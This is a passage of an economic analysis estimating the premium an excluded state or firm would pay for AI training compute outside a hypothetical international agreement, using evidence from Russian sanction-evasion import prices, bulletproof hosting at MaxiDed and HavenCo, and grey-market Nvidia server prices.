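|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | War-critical goods from China | China's other customers | 2025, to August | About 300% |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | War-critical goods from all suppliers | All other importers | Most of the war | Under 50% |
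| Simola | Military and dual-use goods from China | Price change for other countries | Early 2021 to early 2023 | About 59% |
| Simola | Military and dual-use goods from Turkey | Price change for other countries | Early 2021 to early 2023 | About 51% |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Strategic goods from non-sanctioning countries | Price change for other destinations | To June 2024 | 122% at the border, 45% before freight |
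| Chupilkin and colleagues | Western brands | Neutral brands sold to Russia | To December 2023 | 20–25%, or 34% if the owner withdrew |

### Does a dominant supplier charge more?

China's share of Russia's war-critical imports rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%. Apart from a brief spike when the sanctions began, the premium Russia paid China didn't increase until 2023, when China started exporting much more of these goods to Russia. The premium then doubled quickly and kept rising with China's share. If the larger share caused the higher premium, a haven that was the only available host could charge far more than one with competitors.

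Two trends rising together over four years aren't enough evidence to settle this, because Russian demand was also growing as the military industry expanded, and the goods Russia ordered from China were changing.

Computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal parts to precise shapes, fit the theory best. Before the war, Russia bought nearly all of them from countries that later imposed sanctions, and paid only a modest premium on the few it bought from China. After it switched to Chinese suppliers, the premium rose to nearly 300%. Risinger and Hilgenstock say that Russia has almost no alternative and buys too little to bargain. Of their six groups of goods, this is the only one in which Russia's imports have risen since the bans began.

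Electronics fit it badly. China's share rose in all six groups, but the premium Russia pays China is smallest for integrated circuits and for a group that includes radio and satellite-navigation equipment. China's share of Russia's imports of static converters, which include power supplies, rose from about half in 2021 to 95% in 2025, yet Russia pays hardly more than the world price for the group they belong to. A group's average may hide a high premium on one product.

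Small suppliers raised their prices too. China accounted for 70% to 80% of Russia's imports of sanctioned technology in early 2023, while Turkey, Serbia and Bosnia together accounted for 4% to 8%, according to Simola. But Turkish prices rose about as much as Chinese ones. Emlinger and Lefebvre list India, Turkey, Uzbekistan and Serbia among the countries that raised their prices to Russia the most, and all four sell Russia far less than China does.

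A country's share of trade is a poor measure of its companies' power over prices. Many Chinese companies make power supplies, and any of them can undercut the others, whereas few factories anywhere make the best machine tools. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that suppliers can charge more when buyers have no alternative and the sellers don't compete with one another. A government that licensed every data centre on its territory could limit competition among them, which Chinese exporters as a group have not been able to do among themselves.

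#### New suppliers were cheaper

Emlinger and Lefebvre found that Russia's new suppliers were cheaper than its old ones, which seems to contradict a high Chinese premium. In 2021, Russia paid on average 78% more for goods from countries that would later impose sanctions than for goods in the same categories from other countries, so switching suppliers lowered its average price. Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that if Russia had kept its pre-war mix of products and suppliers, its import prices would have jumped by more than 50% during 2022 before settling about 20% above their level at the end of 2021.

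But a supplier can be cheap and still charge a large premium. Suppose a German machine costs $100, and a Chinese one costs $50 for most customers but $80 for Russian ones. A Russian factory that switches to the Chinese machine pays 20% less than before but 60% more than most customers, and that 60% is the exclusion premium. The Chinese machine may also be worse, a loss that no price index includes. A buyer of computing power could be in the same position if it gave up B300s for a cheaper accelerator that took longer to train a model.

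#### Who resells, and who imports

Some of the premium may go to middlemen rather than manufacturers. Egorov and colleagues found that imports of sanctioned products from countries friendly to Russia rose by close to 150%, and that nearly all of the increase was in goods made elsewhere, particularly in sanctioning countries. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, found only limited evidence of such resale. Ito checked whether a third country's imports of a product from the European Union moved with its exports of that product to Russia, which would miss a Western-brand device made in China. Egorov and colleagues could see the country of origin for each shipment.

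Reselling ordinary goods doesn't seem to have been very profitable. According to Emlinger and Lefebvre, exporters' prices to Russia rose about 5% for products that third countries were probably reselling from sanctioning countries, and about 27% for other products. Competition among traders may have limited the increase on resold goods. Chupilkin and colleagues report that almost a quarter of Russia's Western-brand imports after the invasion came through combinations of product, brand and exporting country that hadn't existed before.

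Before the war, a Western brand often had a single official distributor in Russia. Once it began, many new companies imported the same goods and the largest importer's share fell, so Chupilkin and colleagues doubt that Russian importers' market power explains the price rises. Smaller importers may have got worse terms than a large official distributor would have, though nobody has measured this.

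### Accelerators for Russia and Iran

No study has measured what Russia or Iran pays for AI accelerators. The only evidence is sellers' claims and advertisements. A Shenzhen dealer told the Washington Post that he sold to Russians and Iranians, but Tom's Hardware and the other reports of the visit give no price or quantity for those sales. His claim is the only evidence on Iran.

WireScreen, a business-intelligence company, studied several Chinese resellers that offer restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* describes its findings on one of them, Foshan Runli Technology. Runli advertised a single B300 server on its Russian-language Telegram channel in September 2026. On 12 October it advertised 80, which would hold 640 accelerators in total. It also listed two H200 servers.

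WireScreen found no prices, and it couldn't confirm that Runli had ever shipped a restricted Nvidia chip. Trade records show that the company sent semiconductors and servers to Russian firms over the past three years, but they don't identify who made the processors. One customer was PSK Patriot, a St Petersburg electronics company that says it works on state defence orders. The European Union sanctioned it in October.

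TechRadar valued the 80 servers at about $80 million, using the price that Reuters reported in April. At October's Chinese price of about $2.8 million each, they would have been worth $224 million. A dealer who could deliver to either country would want roughly the Chinese price from a Russian buyer too, so that price is a rough minimum for what Russians would have had to pay, if the servers existed. There is reason to doubt that they did, since a dealer with 80 B300 servers in October could probably have sold them in China without advertising on Telegram. Runli may have been hoping to find the servers once it had a customer, as many of the brokers in Shenzhen were.

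There is some Russian demand for advanced AI chips. TechRadar reports that Gamers Nexus, a computer-hardware review outlet, published a message in which a Chinese factory asked an American computer company for H100s and H200s on behalf of Russian customers. An insider said the company refused. But WireScreen notes that Russia isn't developing frontier AI models and mainly uses advanced chips in its defence industry. A defence contractor may want a few servers for design and simulation, but whatever it pays for them, it isn't bidding for the thousands of accelerators that a large training run needs.

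### Why B300 servers became more expensive than most Russian imports

The premium on a B300 server in China had reached roughly 275% to 450% by November 2026. Russia's overall premium on war-critical goods never reached that range for long, and it fell in 2025, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock's *Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology* (2026). They say the fall needs further investigation. Only Russia's premium on goods from China, including machine tools, is in the same range as the November server premium.

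Substitutes explain much of the difference. Ito estimates that the European Union's bans cut its exports of high-priority goods to Russia by 93%. But increased exports from friendly countries made up for about half of the fall in EU exports of sanctioned goods in 2022 and almost all of the further fall in 2023. Those figures measure value, and prices had risen, so a smaller share of the quantity was replaced. Emlinger and Lefebvre, who measured volumes, found that other suppliers had fully replaced the lost imports for 73% of strategic products by 2023. That share counts small and large categories equally, so it is compatible with KSE's finding that the total value of war-critical imports was down by more than half for an extended period.

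Russian factories that couldn't get German power supplies could buy Chinese ones, but Chinese AI developers that couldn't get B300s in 2026 had to accept slower chips or outbid other buyers.

Enforcement also differed. Simola points out that Chinese companies selling their own products to Russia aren't evading sanctions, because China never adopted them. They don't need to charge extra for the risk of seizure or prison at home. In December 2023 the US threatened foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry, but Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium that Russia paid China. Importers may have paid higher bank charges and agents' fees separately, and customs values wouldn't include those.

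The crackdown on smuggled servers, by contrast, pushed up prices in China. A manufacturer's own limits on sales can also raise prices. Western brands became most expensive in Russia when their owners refused to sell there at all, and Nvidia's cut to its list of authorised buyers in Asia may have raised B300 prices.

Russia's experience suggests that a premium can last for years after traders have adapted. The extra cost of Western brands stopped rising by mid-2023 but was still about 25% at the end of that year, even though new traders and importers had entered the market. Competition may have reduced their profits without removing the cost of the extra middlemen. It is too early to tell whether B300 prices will follow a similar pattern.

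## What do customers pay for hosting that ignores the law?

Bulletproof hosting providers rent servers to customers they knowingly allow to break the rules, and they ignore complaints and police requests about those customers. At MaxiDed, a large provider whose internal records researchers have studied, the median price was 40% to 54% above that of ordinary hosting. For the activities most likely to cause trouble, it was about 3.5 times the ordinary price. The servers themselves are ordinary, so customers paid the extra only for impunity.

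### Advertised prices in 2015 and 2020

The security company Trend Micro has twice surveyed this market. *Criminal Hideouts for Lease* (Goncharov, July 2015) sorted offers by how risky the customer's content was for the host. Servers for low-risk content cost as little as $2 a month. For medium-risk content, a dedicated server (a whole machine) cost about $70 and a virtual private server (a slice of a machine that works like a separate one) about $20. Hosting for high-risk content started at $300. One provider, RandServers, accepted nearly anything and charged from $100 for a virtual server to $300 for a dedicated one, though customers complained that its virtual servers were unstable.

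Goncharov gives no ordinary prices for comparison, but MaxiDed also sold ordinary servers, at median prices between 2011 and 2018 of $95 for a dedicated server and $25 for a virtual one. Goncharov's high-risk price is at least 216% above MaxiDed's ordinary price, while his medium-risk prices are 20% to 26% below. Criminals probably weren't getting a discount, because his $70 price for a dedicated server was a starting price, and the cheapest machines are usually the weakest.

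Five years later, *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting*, a three-part Trend Micro study by Kropotov, McArdle and Yarochkin, reported that most bulletproof hosts were fairly normal companies that charged more for serving customers up to the limit of local law. One advertisement offered access to hacked computers in the United States from $3, or from $6 with a guarantee that they would work for 12 hours. Hacked machines are the cheapest kind of criminal hosting, but they are stolen, so their price can't be compared with a legal rent.

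Prices for several other criminal services fell between the two surveys. In *Shifts in Underground Markets*, Fuentes found that the starting price of stolen American credit card numbers fell from $20 in 2015 to $1 in 2020, probably because there were too many for sale. Scanned identity documents stayed at about $5. She does not compare hosting prices between the two surveys.

All these prices date from before Western governments sanctioned several bulletproof hosts in 2025. The sanctions may have raised prices, because a host with thin margins has to pass most of any new cost on to its customers.

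### What MaxiDed charged

Dutch and Thai police shut down the hosting company MaxiDed in May 2018 and seized its servers. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analyses seven years of its prices, orders and payments. MaxiDed had its legal seat in Dominica, a Caribbean island state, and worked as a marketplace. Fourteen outside merchants listed servers belonging to ordinary hosting companies and stated which kinds of abuse each package allowed. MaxiDed took 20% of each sale. Customers paid in advance and saw only MaxiDed's name.

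The median dedicated server cost $146 a month if the package allowed abuse and $95 if it didn't. For virtual servers, the medians were $35 and $25, respectively. Noroozian and colleagues also sorted the packages into five groups by the riskiest activity each allowed. The premiums below are relative to the $50 median for packages that allowed no abuse.

| Riskiest activity allowed | Median monthly price | Premium | Median lease | Servers shut down early |
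|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | – | 91 days | 16% |
| Piracy, streaming, adult content | $67 | 34% | 92 days | 18% |
| Anonymous connections, bulk file sharing | $55 | 10% | 90 days | 23% |
| Gambling, link spam, unlicensed pharmacies | $108 | 115% | 61 days | 20% |
| Scanning the internet for weak machines | $164 | 228% | 46 days | 15% |
| Sending traffic with forged addresses | $174 | 248% | 31 days | 19% |

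The largest premiums are probably overestimates because each group mixes dedicated and virtual servers. If every package in the last group was for a dedicated server, the right baseline would be $95, and the premium would be 83%. The 40% and 54% premiums match servers only by type, so some of the gap may reflect better hardware.

Another bias makes the premium look smaller than it was. MaxiDed added up to 40% to the cost of the servers it sold on its own account. If its ordinary $95 server included a markup in that range, the same machine cost $68 to $95 from the original company. A customer who paid $146 was then paying 54% to 115% more than someone who bought directly from that company.

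These are also list prices, and customers ordered only about a fifth of the packages that allowed abuse. Some customers avoided the premium by buying ordinary packages and breaking the rules. MaxiDed's administrators disapproved because they wanted those customers to buy the packages that allowed abuse.

#### Customers bore the risk of a shutdown

MaxiDed gave no refund when the original hosting company cut a server off. In the group that allowed forged addresses, 19% of servers went down early, and the median affected customer lost 6 days of a lease that typically lasted 31. The lost days were worth roughly 4% of the rent across the group. For anonymous connections and file sharing, where leases were longer, the same calculation gives about 7%. Some customers also had to pay to get a suspended server back. MaxiDed asked one for $300, about two months' rent on the median dedicated server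 that allowed abuse.

So customers paid the premium more for permission to do risky things than for protection against losing the server. Servers that allowed the riskiest activities went down no more often than the others, partly because customers rented them for shorter periods, and customers bore the loss when a server did go down. The premium presumably went mainly to merchants for the trouble of dealing with the companies whose servers they resold. A buyer of training capacity would need much more than permission, because a run that stops after three weeks produces only a half-trained model.

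### Why the host made so little money

MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over seven years and paid $3.1 million to merchants and hosting companies. The remaining $280,000, or 8% of revenue, had to cover staff, offices and equipment. Its best year was 2013, when it made $278,000 before those costs. In 2017 it lost $306,000.

MaxiDed's owners also ran DepFile, a file-sharing business that was a major distributor of child sexual abuse material. DepFile made these results look worse by leaving $399,000 in MaxiDed server bills unpaid. If it had paid, MaxiDed's total profit would have been about $680,000, still under $100,000 a year.

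Supply far exceeded demand. Customers ordered only 3,066 of the 14,931 packages that allowed abuse. The servers came from 394 hosting companies, so no merchant had anything that another couldn't get. Entry was also cheap, because a merchant could buy the server after the customer had paid. Customers on leases of one to three months could easily switch merchants. Kropotov and colleagues describe a comparison site that covered more than 1,000 hosting services and had a page that rated them on bulletproofness.

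Two merchants made 70% of the sales of packages that allowed abuse, but they had little power over prices. Similarly, China's many manufacturers dominate Russia's power supply imports but can't charge Russia much above the world price.

The merchants may have kept more of the premium than MaxiDed did. After MaxiDed's 20% fee, a merchant received $117 of the $146 paid for a median dedicated server. If the server cost the merchant $68 to $95, it kept $22 to $49, or 19% to 42% of what it received. At those margins, the eleven merchants together would have kept between $300,000 and $670,000 of the $1.59 million that MaxiDed paid them over seven years. This is a rough estimate, because Noroozian and colleagues had no records of what merchants paid for the servers.

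MaxiDed is also only one company. Kropotov and colleagues write that many bulletproof hosts have slim margins, but they cite the MaxiDed study, so this may not be independent evidence. They also report that the few providers that try to accept any content can charge even more, and that police usually shut these down soon. A host that expects to last only a year or two needs high prices to make the business worthwhile, so its high prices would mostly compensate for risk.

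#### Cheap hosting for a lucrative business

Hosting could be worth much more to a customer than its low price. DepFile made a profit of $4.4 million on revenue of $12.9 million between 2013 and 2018. That profit was about eleven times its $399,000 server bill. A hosting provider with no competitors might have charged DepFile several times the going rate, but any merchant who tried that on MaxiDed's marketplace would have lost the sale.

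Most customers were much smaller. The 6,782 people who bought a server from MaxiDed spent an average of about $500 each over the seven years.

### HavenCo and the value of a haven's word

HavenCo tried to sell hosting that no government could reach. It opened in 2000 on a wartime antiaircraft platform in the North Sea, seven miles off the British coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it a state, the Principality of Sealand. HavenCo's American founders opposed government censorship of the internet and wanted to host unpopular speech, so their intended customers were quite different from MaxiDed's.

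In *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, a legal history, Grimmelmann (2012) argues that HavenCo failed because it had too little law to rely on. It needed other countries to recognise Sealand, and it needed Sealand's own law to protect it from Sealand's rulers. In his account, the law meant to protect HavenCo existed only formally, without the institutions that make and enforce law. This differs from the usual explanation, which is that ordinary governments proved stronger than a start-up on an offshore platform.

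Sealand's claim to recognition was weak. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV*, a post on a legal blog, Sealand's supporters counted it as recognition when foreign officials stamped Sealand passports, or when a diplomat came to negotiate during a hostage crisis in 1978. The governments concerned generally said they had not meant to recognize Sealand. The post also notes that a host's property is never secure if the local government can change the law at will. HavenCo's founders knew this, and a similar worry was one reason they had left the Caribbean island of Anguilla.

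A haven for AI training would probably be a recognised state with courts and a power grid, so it wouldn't share Sealand's lack of recognition. It could still have Sealand's other problem, because its government could seize the accelerators, raise its price halfway through a training run or give in to foreign pressure. Customers who doubted its promises would pay less or pay later.

### Would an AI developer pay the same premium?

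In late November 2026 a permitted buyer paid about $7.19 per GPU-hour for a B300. Adding MaxiDed's markup of 40% to 54% would raise that to $10 to $11, and adding the 248% charged for the riskiest group would raise it to $25. The Chinese companies that rented abroad before the remote-access rule paid a much smaller premium, equivalent to 5% to 10% in the best-documented case, but they and their providers mostly believed the rentals were legal.

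The two markets differ most obviously in scale. At its peak MaxiDed managed 1,620 servers of all kinds, spread across many companies. Renting 10,000 B300s would cost about $1.7 million a day at the November rate, so seven years of MaxiDed's revenue would pay for about two days. At roughly 2 kilowatts per accelerator, the cluster would draw about 20 megawatts. Few sites have that much spare power, and fewer could get the accelerators, so a customer training a model would have only a handful of possible hosts, while MaxiDed's merchants had 394 suppliers. Having so few hosts should raise the premium more than any other difference, because competition kept MaxiDed's prices down.

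Moving is also much harder for an AI developer than it was for MaxiDed's riskiest customers, who treated servers as disposable and lost a median of six days when one went down. A developer can save a copy of a half-trained model and resume elsewhere, but only if another cluster of similar size is free. Once training has begun, the host can demand more money, so a careful customer would want protection against that before signing.

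A 20-megawatt data centre is easy to detect, and a single customer's training run can occupy all of it. Other governments would probably know which country was hosting it and could punish that country directly. The host would want customers to cover the expected cost of that punishment.

The work may also be worth more. A state that believes a powerful model would give it a military or economic advantage could value the training run at many times its cost, as DepFile did its hosting. But that value is only an upper limit on the price, and how close a host can get to it depends on the buyer's alternatives. A rich state could buy accelerators and build its own data centre, which few of MaxiDed's customers had any reason to consider.

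Another difference would lower the premium. MaxiDed's two alleged operators faced arrest, but a company that trains models with its own government's permission commits no crime at home, so it would need compensation for the risk of prison only if its staff travelled or did business abroad. Chinese exporters to Russia are in the same position.

A single large customer is also cheaper to serve and harder to overcharge. MaxiDed handled 26,562 support tickets on $3.4 million of revenue, or one for every $128. A training host would negotiate one contract and spread the fixed costs of dealing with foreign governments over hundreds of millions of dollars. Once it had built a data centre that permitted customers might refuse to use, the host would depend on its tenant about as much as the tenant depended on it. Landlords in Southeast Asia depended on their Chinese tenants in this way before the remote-access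 rule.

The quoted price would also depend on who bears the risk of a shutdown. MaxiDed kept its prices low by making customers pay in advance and giving no refunds, which was tolerable when a month cost $174. A developer asked to risk $100 million on the same terms would probably insist that the host share the loss, and the host would charge for that. Two hosts could then quote very different prices for the same capacity and the same chance of interruption, only because their contracts divided the loss from a shutdown differently.

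## How much would an excluded state or firm pay for a whole training run?

A developer shut out by an AI agreement would probably pay about 80% more than a permitted buyer for enough computing power to train a large model, though it might pay as little as 10% more or as much as 300% more. A run of 20 million GPU-hours costs about $144 million at the market rent of late November 2026, so the excluded developer would pay about $260 million, with a range of $160 million to $575 million. No such agreement exists and nobody has bought such a run, so these estimates are based on what buyers paid for other things, mostly single servers and leases that customers believed were legal.

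### Inferring demand from a price

When servers are scarce, dealers can raise the price until the number of remaining buyers matches the number of machines. The price then roughly equals the most the last buyer served would pay. That is less than the keenest buyer would have paid and more than anyone who dropped out would have. Suppose ten buyers each want one B300 server, for which permitted buyers pay $600,000.

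| Buyer | Most it would pay | If three servers are for sale | If eight are for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5.0M | Buys | Buys |
| B | $3.6M | Buys | Buys |
| C | $3.0M | Buys | Buys |
| D | $2.5M | Drops out | Buys |
| E | $2.0M | Drops out | Buys |
| F | $1.7M | Drops out | Buys |
| G | $1.4M | Drops out | Buys |
| H | $1.1M | Drops out | Buys |
| I | $0.8M | Drops out | Drops out |
| J | $0.7M | Drops out | Drops out |
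| Highest price that sells them all | | $3.0M | $1.1M |
| Premium | | 400% | 83% |

With three servers the premium is 400%, although buyer A would have paid $2 million more than it did. With eight servers the premium falls to 83%, even though each buyer values a server as much as before. The eight servers would sell for $8.8 million in total, slightly less than the three did, rather than the $24 million that the three-server price would suggest.

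Multiplying the grey-market price by the number of chips requested would overstate what buyers would pay. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked Washington for permission to ship 3.4 million H200s and similar AMD chips to China, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. If all had been H200s, their rated computing power would equal that of about a million B300s. At the Chinese grey-market price of about $375,000 each, according to Freedom Bunker, a million B300s would cost $375 billion. That is more than seven times the $50 billion at which The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* values China's whole AI chip market. The applicants wanted the chips at Nvidia's legal price, and some probably asked for more than they needed because they expected their requests to be cut.

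The marginal buyer of a B300 server in 2026 probably wasn't training a large model. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that chip shortages hurt Chinese developers most when they tried to serve customers, and Moonshot admitted that its new Kimi K2 model was slow. In April 2026 the big technology companies wanted the cheapest hardware for generating tokens, according to The Standard. Speculators were buying too.

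A developer that needs 1,250 servers might pay more for each one if they all came together on fast links. The closest evidence is for the H200. Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Spot "Cleared by the Hour"* found in September 2026 that 58% of offers were for 32 servers or more, while 60% of enquiries were for fewer than ten. On 16 September one seller wanted 5.7 million yuan each for 256 servers, and the quote for eight of the same model was 5.75 million each with tax. The bulk buyer would have paid less than 1% less per server if the price for 256 included the 13% tax, and about 12% more if it did not. The 256 servers had only about as much rated computing power as 600 B300s, or 6% of a cluster of 10,000 B300s.

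### What limits the price

A customer's best alternative limits what it will pay a host. There are five main alternatives, and most of them became slower or more expensive for Chinese firms in 2026.

#### Chinese accelerators

The Standard reports that in September 2026 Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the Ascend 950DT, its most advanced accelerator card. At 20 million yuan for a server, each B300 costs 2.5 million, about ten times as much as a 950DT. A buyer that needed fewer than ten Huawei cards to replace each B300 in training would save money by switching. The true break-even is a little lower, because the server's price also covers processors, memory and networking. At the compliant price, one B300 costs about the same as two 950DTs.

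Huawei's price had risen by 20% to 50% in two months. An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that feed it data quickly, and the US restricts exports of the advanced kinds to China. Chinese chipmakers buy some of this memory on the grey market for several times what foreign buyers pay. Prices of Chinese accelerators therefore also include an exclusion premium, and the limit they set on B300 prices rises when the US tightens its controls.

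Chinese AI chips are also hard to get. In August 2025 Chinese manufacturers aimed to triple their output by 2026, according to the Slovak magazine Trend's *Čína zrýchľuje produkciu čipov pre umelú inteligenciu*. At the end of 2026 production still couldn't keep up with demand, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Its sources said that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and might move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes. Three sources expected Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment to slow.

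After losing access abroad, these firms seem to be planning to spend less and buy Chinese chips. If they valued Nvidia's chips at anything like November's grey-market price, we would expect them to raise their budgets instead. Fear of sanctions is part of the reason, so their plans are an imperfect measure of demand, but they do suggest that the biggest firms would pay far less than $3 million a server when buying in bulk.

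It is uncertain whether a developer can train a leading model on Chinese accelerators. Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that American rules then allowed. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, use this case to argue that better software can make up for worse hardware. But they compare the model only with other freely available ones, and two years later Tencent was still planning to spend billions on Nvidia. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can stay reliable through long training runs.

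Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China has enough green energy to get by with a larger number of less efficient chips. He is probably right about cost, and a shortage of chips is a bigger problem than a shortage of power. A B300 with its share of other equipment draws about 2 kilowatts, which costs $0.30 an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 4% of the market rent. Chips that used three times as much electricity for the same work would add only another 8% of the rent.

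#### Older Nvidia chips

An H200 server cost 2.1 to 2.2 million yuan in China at the end of 2025 and about 5.75 million by mid-September 2026, according to Shanghai Metals Market. The B300's spot price that month was 2.6 times as high, but a B300 server is 3.4 times as powerful by the US regulators' measure, so the H200 cost about 30% more per unit of rated computing power. The B300's rating depends on very low-precision arithmetic, which suits running models better than training them, so the two were probably closer in value for training.

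Older chips therefore do little to limit the price, because the same buyers want them and their price rises with the B300's. On 7 September a trader told Shanghai Metals Market that the H200 "can't go any higher" because buyers wouldn't accept it. Nine days later quotes were about 6% above the early-September peak. The Insider reports that a Shenzhen dealer expects demand to become very low past a certain price. He may be right, but the earlier trader's experience is a reason for caution, and nobody has yet observed where that price is.

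#### Free models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the parameters. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, beat ChatGPT 4.1 on coding tests and Claude 4 Opus on tests of science knowledge, Mint reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had released those two models in April and May, so on these tests the free model was two or three months behind. Its overall lag was probably longer, since neither comparison included the best reasoning models of the time.

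A state that only wants to use a good model can run a free one on its own machines. It would pay $260 million for a training run only if the new model were worth at least that much more to it than the free one. A firm that sells access to its model would find that price harder to justify, because its customers can also use the free model.

Some of the free models come from developers that are themselves excluded, and new ones may appear less often. Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July. It expects at least a year between major releases if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, another Reuters story, published in The Business Times.

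#### Waiting

Moonshot's forecast is also the best available figure for the cost of waiting. Losing access abroad would delay it by about six months or more, and one person close to the company expected its next flagship model around the middle of 2027. How much a firm would pay to avoid such a delay depends on what the model would earn in the meantime and on how much cheaper training would become:

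largest premium worth paying = profit lost by waiting ÷ compliant cost − share of that cost saved by waiting

Suppose a firm could do the $144 million run for 20% less by waiting six months. If the model would earn $24 million a month in profit, waiting would lose the firm $144 million, or 100% of the compliant cost. Subtracting the 20% saving gives a maximum premium of 80%. A profit of $7 million a month would justify a premium of only about 10%, and a 300% premium would require about $77 million a month.

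The 20% is an assumption. The market rent for a B300 rose by 58% in the year to late November 2026, so any savings would have to come from better methods. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. The Business Times doesn't report an independent check of that claim. A real improvement of that kind would reduce the GPU-hours a buyer needs, and so the total it would pay a host.

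#### A licence

In the year to September 2023, the US export bureau took an average of 38 days to decide export applications for all kinds of goods and refused only 2%, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). By August 2025, an official was describing the backlog as the longest in more than three decades.

Chip licences have been much harder to get. Washington approved about 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to send to China. Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for, but Alibaba got 75,000 of roughly 950,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*, a German repost, adds that the bureau refused requests from ByteDance and Alibaba for over 1.1 million accelerators in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. *H200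 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that most of each firm's allowance also had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia has since stopped shipping even the approved chips.

A licence that worked would set a low limit on what a buyer would pay elsewhere. The US takes 25% of the revenue from licensed H200 sales, so if Nvidia raised its price enough to keep what it earned before, the buyer would pay a third more. Smugglers charge a far larger premium, so a firm with a good chance of approval has reason to wait. The US has no such arrangement for the B300.

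### Firms and states

A firm has to earn back what it pays. Moonshot's abandoned $150 million contract in Indonesia shows how much a start-up could commit. At November's market rent, $150 million buys about 21 million GPU-hours, enough for the whole illustrative run. It buys fewer than 12 million at an 80% premium and about 5 million at a 300% premium. Moonshot could raise more money for a promising model, but investors would see that rivals with legal access could train the same model for much less.

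Tencent could afford any of the three premiums. A run at the highest would cost 13% of the $4.5 billion it had planned to spend on Nvidia chips in 2027. But a company of that size also has more to lose, and companies that already keep Nvidia hardware off their books might refuse openly forbidden capacity at any price. The richest firms may therefore not bid the most.

State programmes don't need a profit, and a government might pay a great deal for a model as good as its rival's. WireScreen's review of Chinese military procurement found hundreds of requests for Nvidia hardware, and Tom's Hardware reports that records of public institutions show orders for banned products. These documents show that state bodies want the chips, but not that any has paid far above the market price or assembled a training cluster.

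A rough comparison based on China Unicom's filing in Hubei shows that the state operator budgeted at most 9% to 14% more for each H200 server than traders were quoting at the time. One project in a calm market isn't enough to estimate what a ministry would pay in a crisis, but nothing in the filing suggests that state buyers ignore price.

The Chinese government also seems to value not depending on foreigners. It wants 70% of the hardware in AI data centres to be Chinese by 2027, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit's *Çin'den yapay zekâ hamlesi*, and state bodies use official lists of recommended chips when they buy. Some local governments have cut electricity prices for data centres to offset the higher power consumption of Chinese chips. A government with those priorities would invest in its own industry before it rented computing power from a foreign provider.

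Secrecy leads to the same choice. A foreign host knows who its tenant is and how much power the machines draw, and it could tell others, by choice or under pressure. A state that cares most about secrecy may be willing to pay a great deal for computing power but little for computing power in another country. It would also compare the cost of renting and owning. At November's asking price, 1,250 servers cost $3.75 billion before buildings and electricity, as much as renting for six or seven runs at the highest premium. A state that planned a long series of runs would try to buy.

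The two kinds of buyer overlap. Business Today reports that more than 30% of the chips Washington approved were for companies on a Pentagon list of firms linked to the Chinese military. A government could also pay a private developer's rent, and then the developer's own profits would be a poor guide to the highest price it could offer.

### What an agreement would change

Whether China joined would matter more than any other feature of an agreement. If China stayed outside, Huawei could keep selling accelerators to excluded buyers, and no host could charge much more than the cost of training on Huawei hardware. If China joined and enforced the limit, those buyers would lose the main source of accelerators that doesn't depend on American permission. There might be no lawful supplier for a run above the limit, leaving smuggled or hidden machines as the only alternative to a haven. A licence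 would help only if the agreement allowed some large runs under supervision.

An agreement could also lower what firms would pay. Today a Chinese company can train a model on rented B300s and sell access to it in most of the world. If member states banned models trained in breach of the limit, the company would lose many of its customers, and the profit in the waiting formula would shrink. But an agreement could raise what a state would pay, because an extra training run that may only keep a country level with its rivals during a race could put it ahead if the others have stopped. Governments are therefore the more likely customers at very high prices.

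Moderate enforcement can make capacity expensive, but stricter enforcement can close the market, because penalties fall on both the buyer and the host. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $300 million for a run and a host would accept as little as $180 million. They can agree on any price in between. If new penalties impose an expected cost of $70 million on each of them, the buyer will pay at most $230 million and the host will want at least $250 million, so there is no deal and no premium to measure.

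A ban on the activity would also change what the premium pays for. If a data centre owned its accelerators legally and broke the rules only by running one very large job, its customer would be paying mainly for the host's willingness to allow the job, as MaxiDed's customers did. Server prices in Shenzhen reflect scarce machines, so they would be a poor guide to this premium.

### Three premiums for a whole run

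The table applies each premium to the market rent of $7.19 per GPU-hour, for a run of 20 million GPU-hours. The last column gives the monthly profit at which a firm would rather pay than wait six months, using the formula above with a 20% saving. The figures exclude staff and data costs.

| Case | Premium | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of the run | Profit that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
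| Low | 10% | $7.91 | $158M | $7M a month |
| Middle | 80% | $12.94 | $259M | $24M a month |
| High | 300% | $28.76 | $575M | $77M a month |

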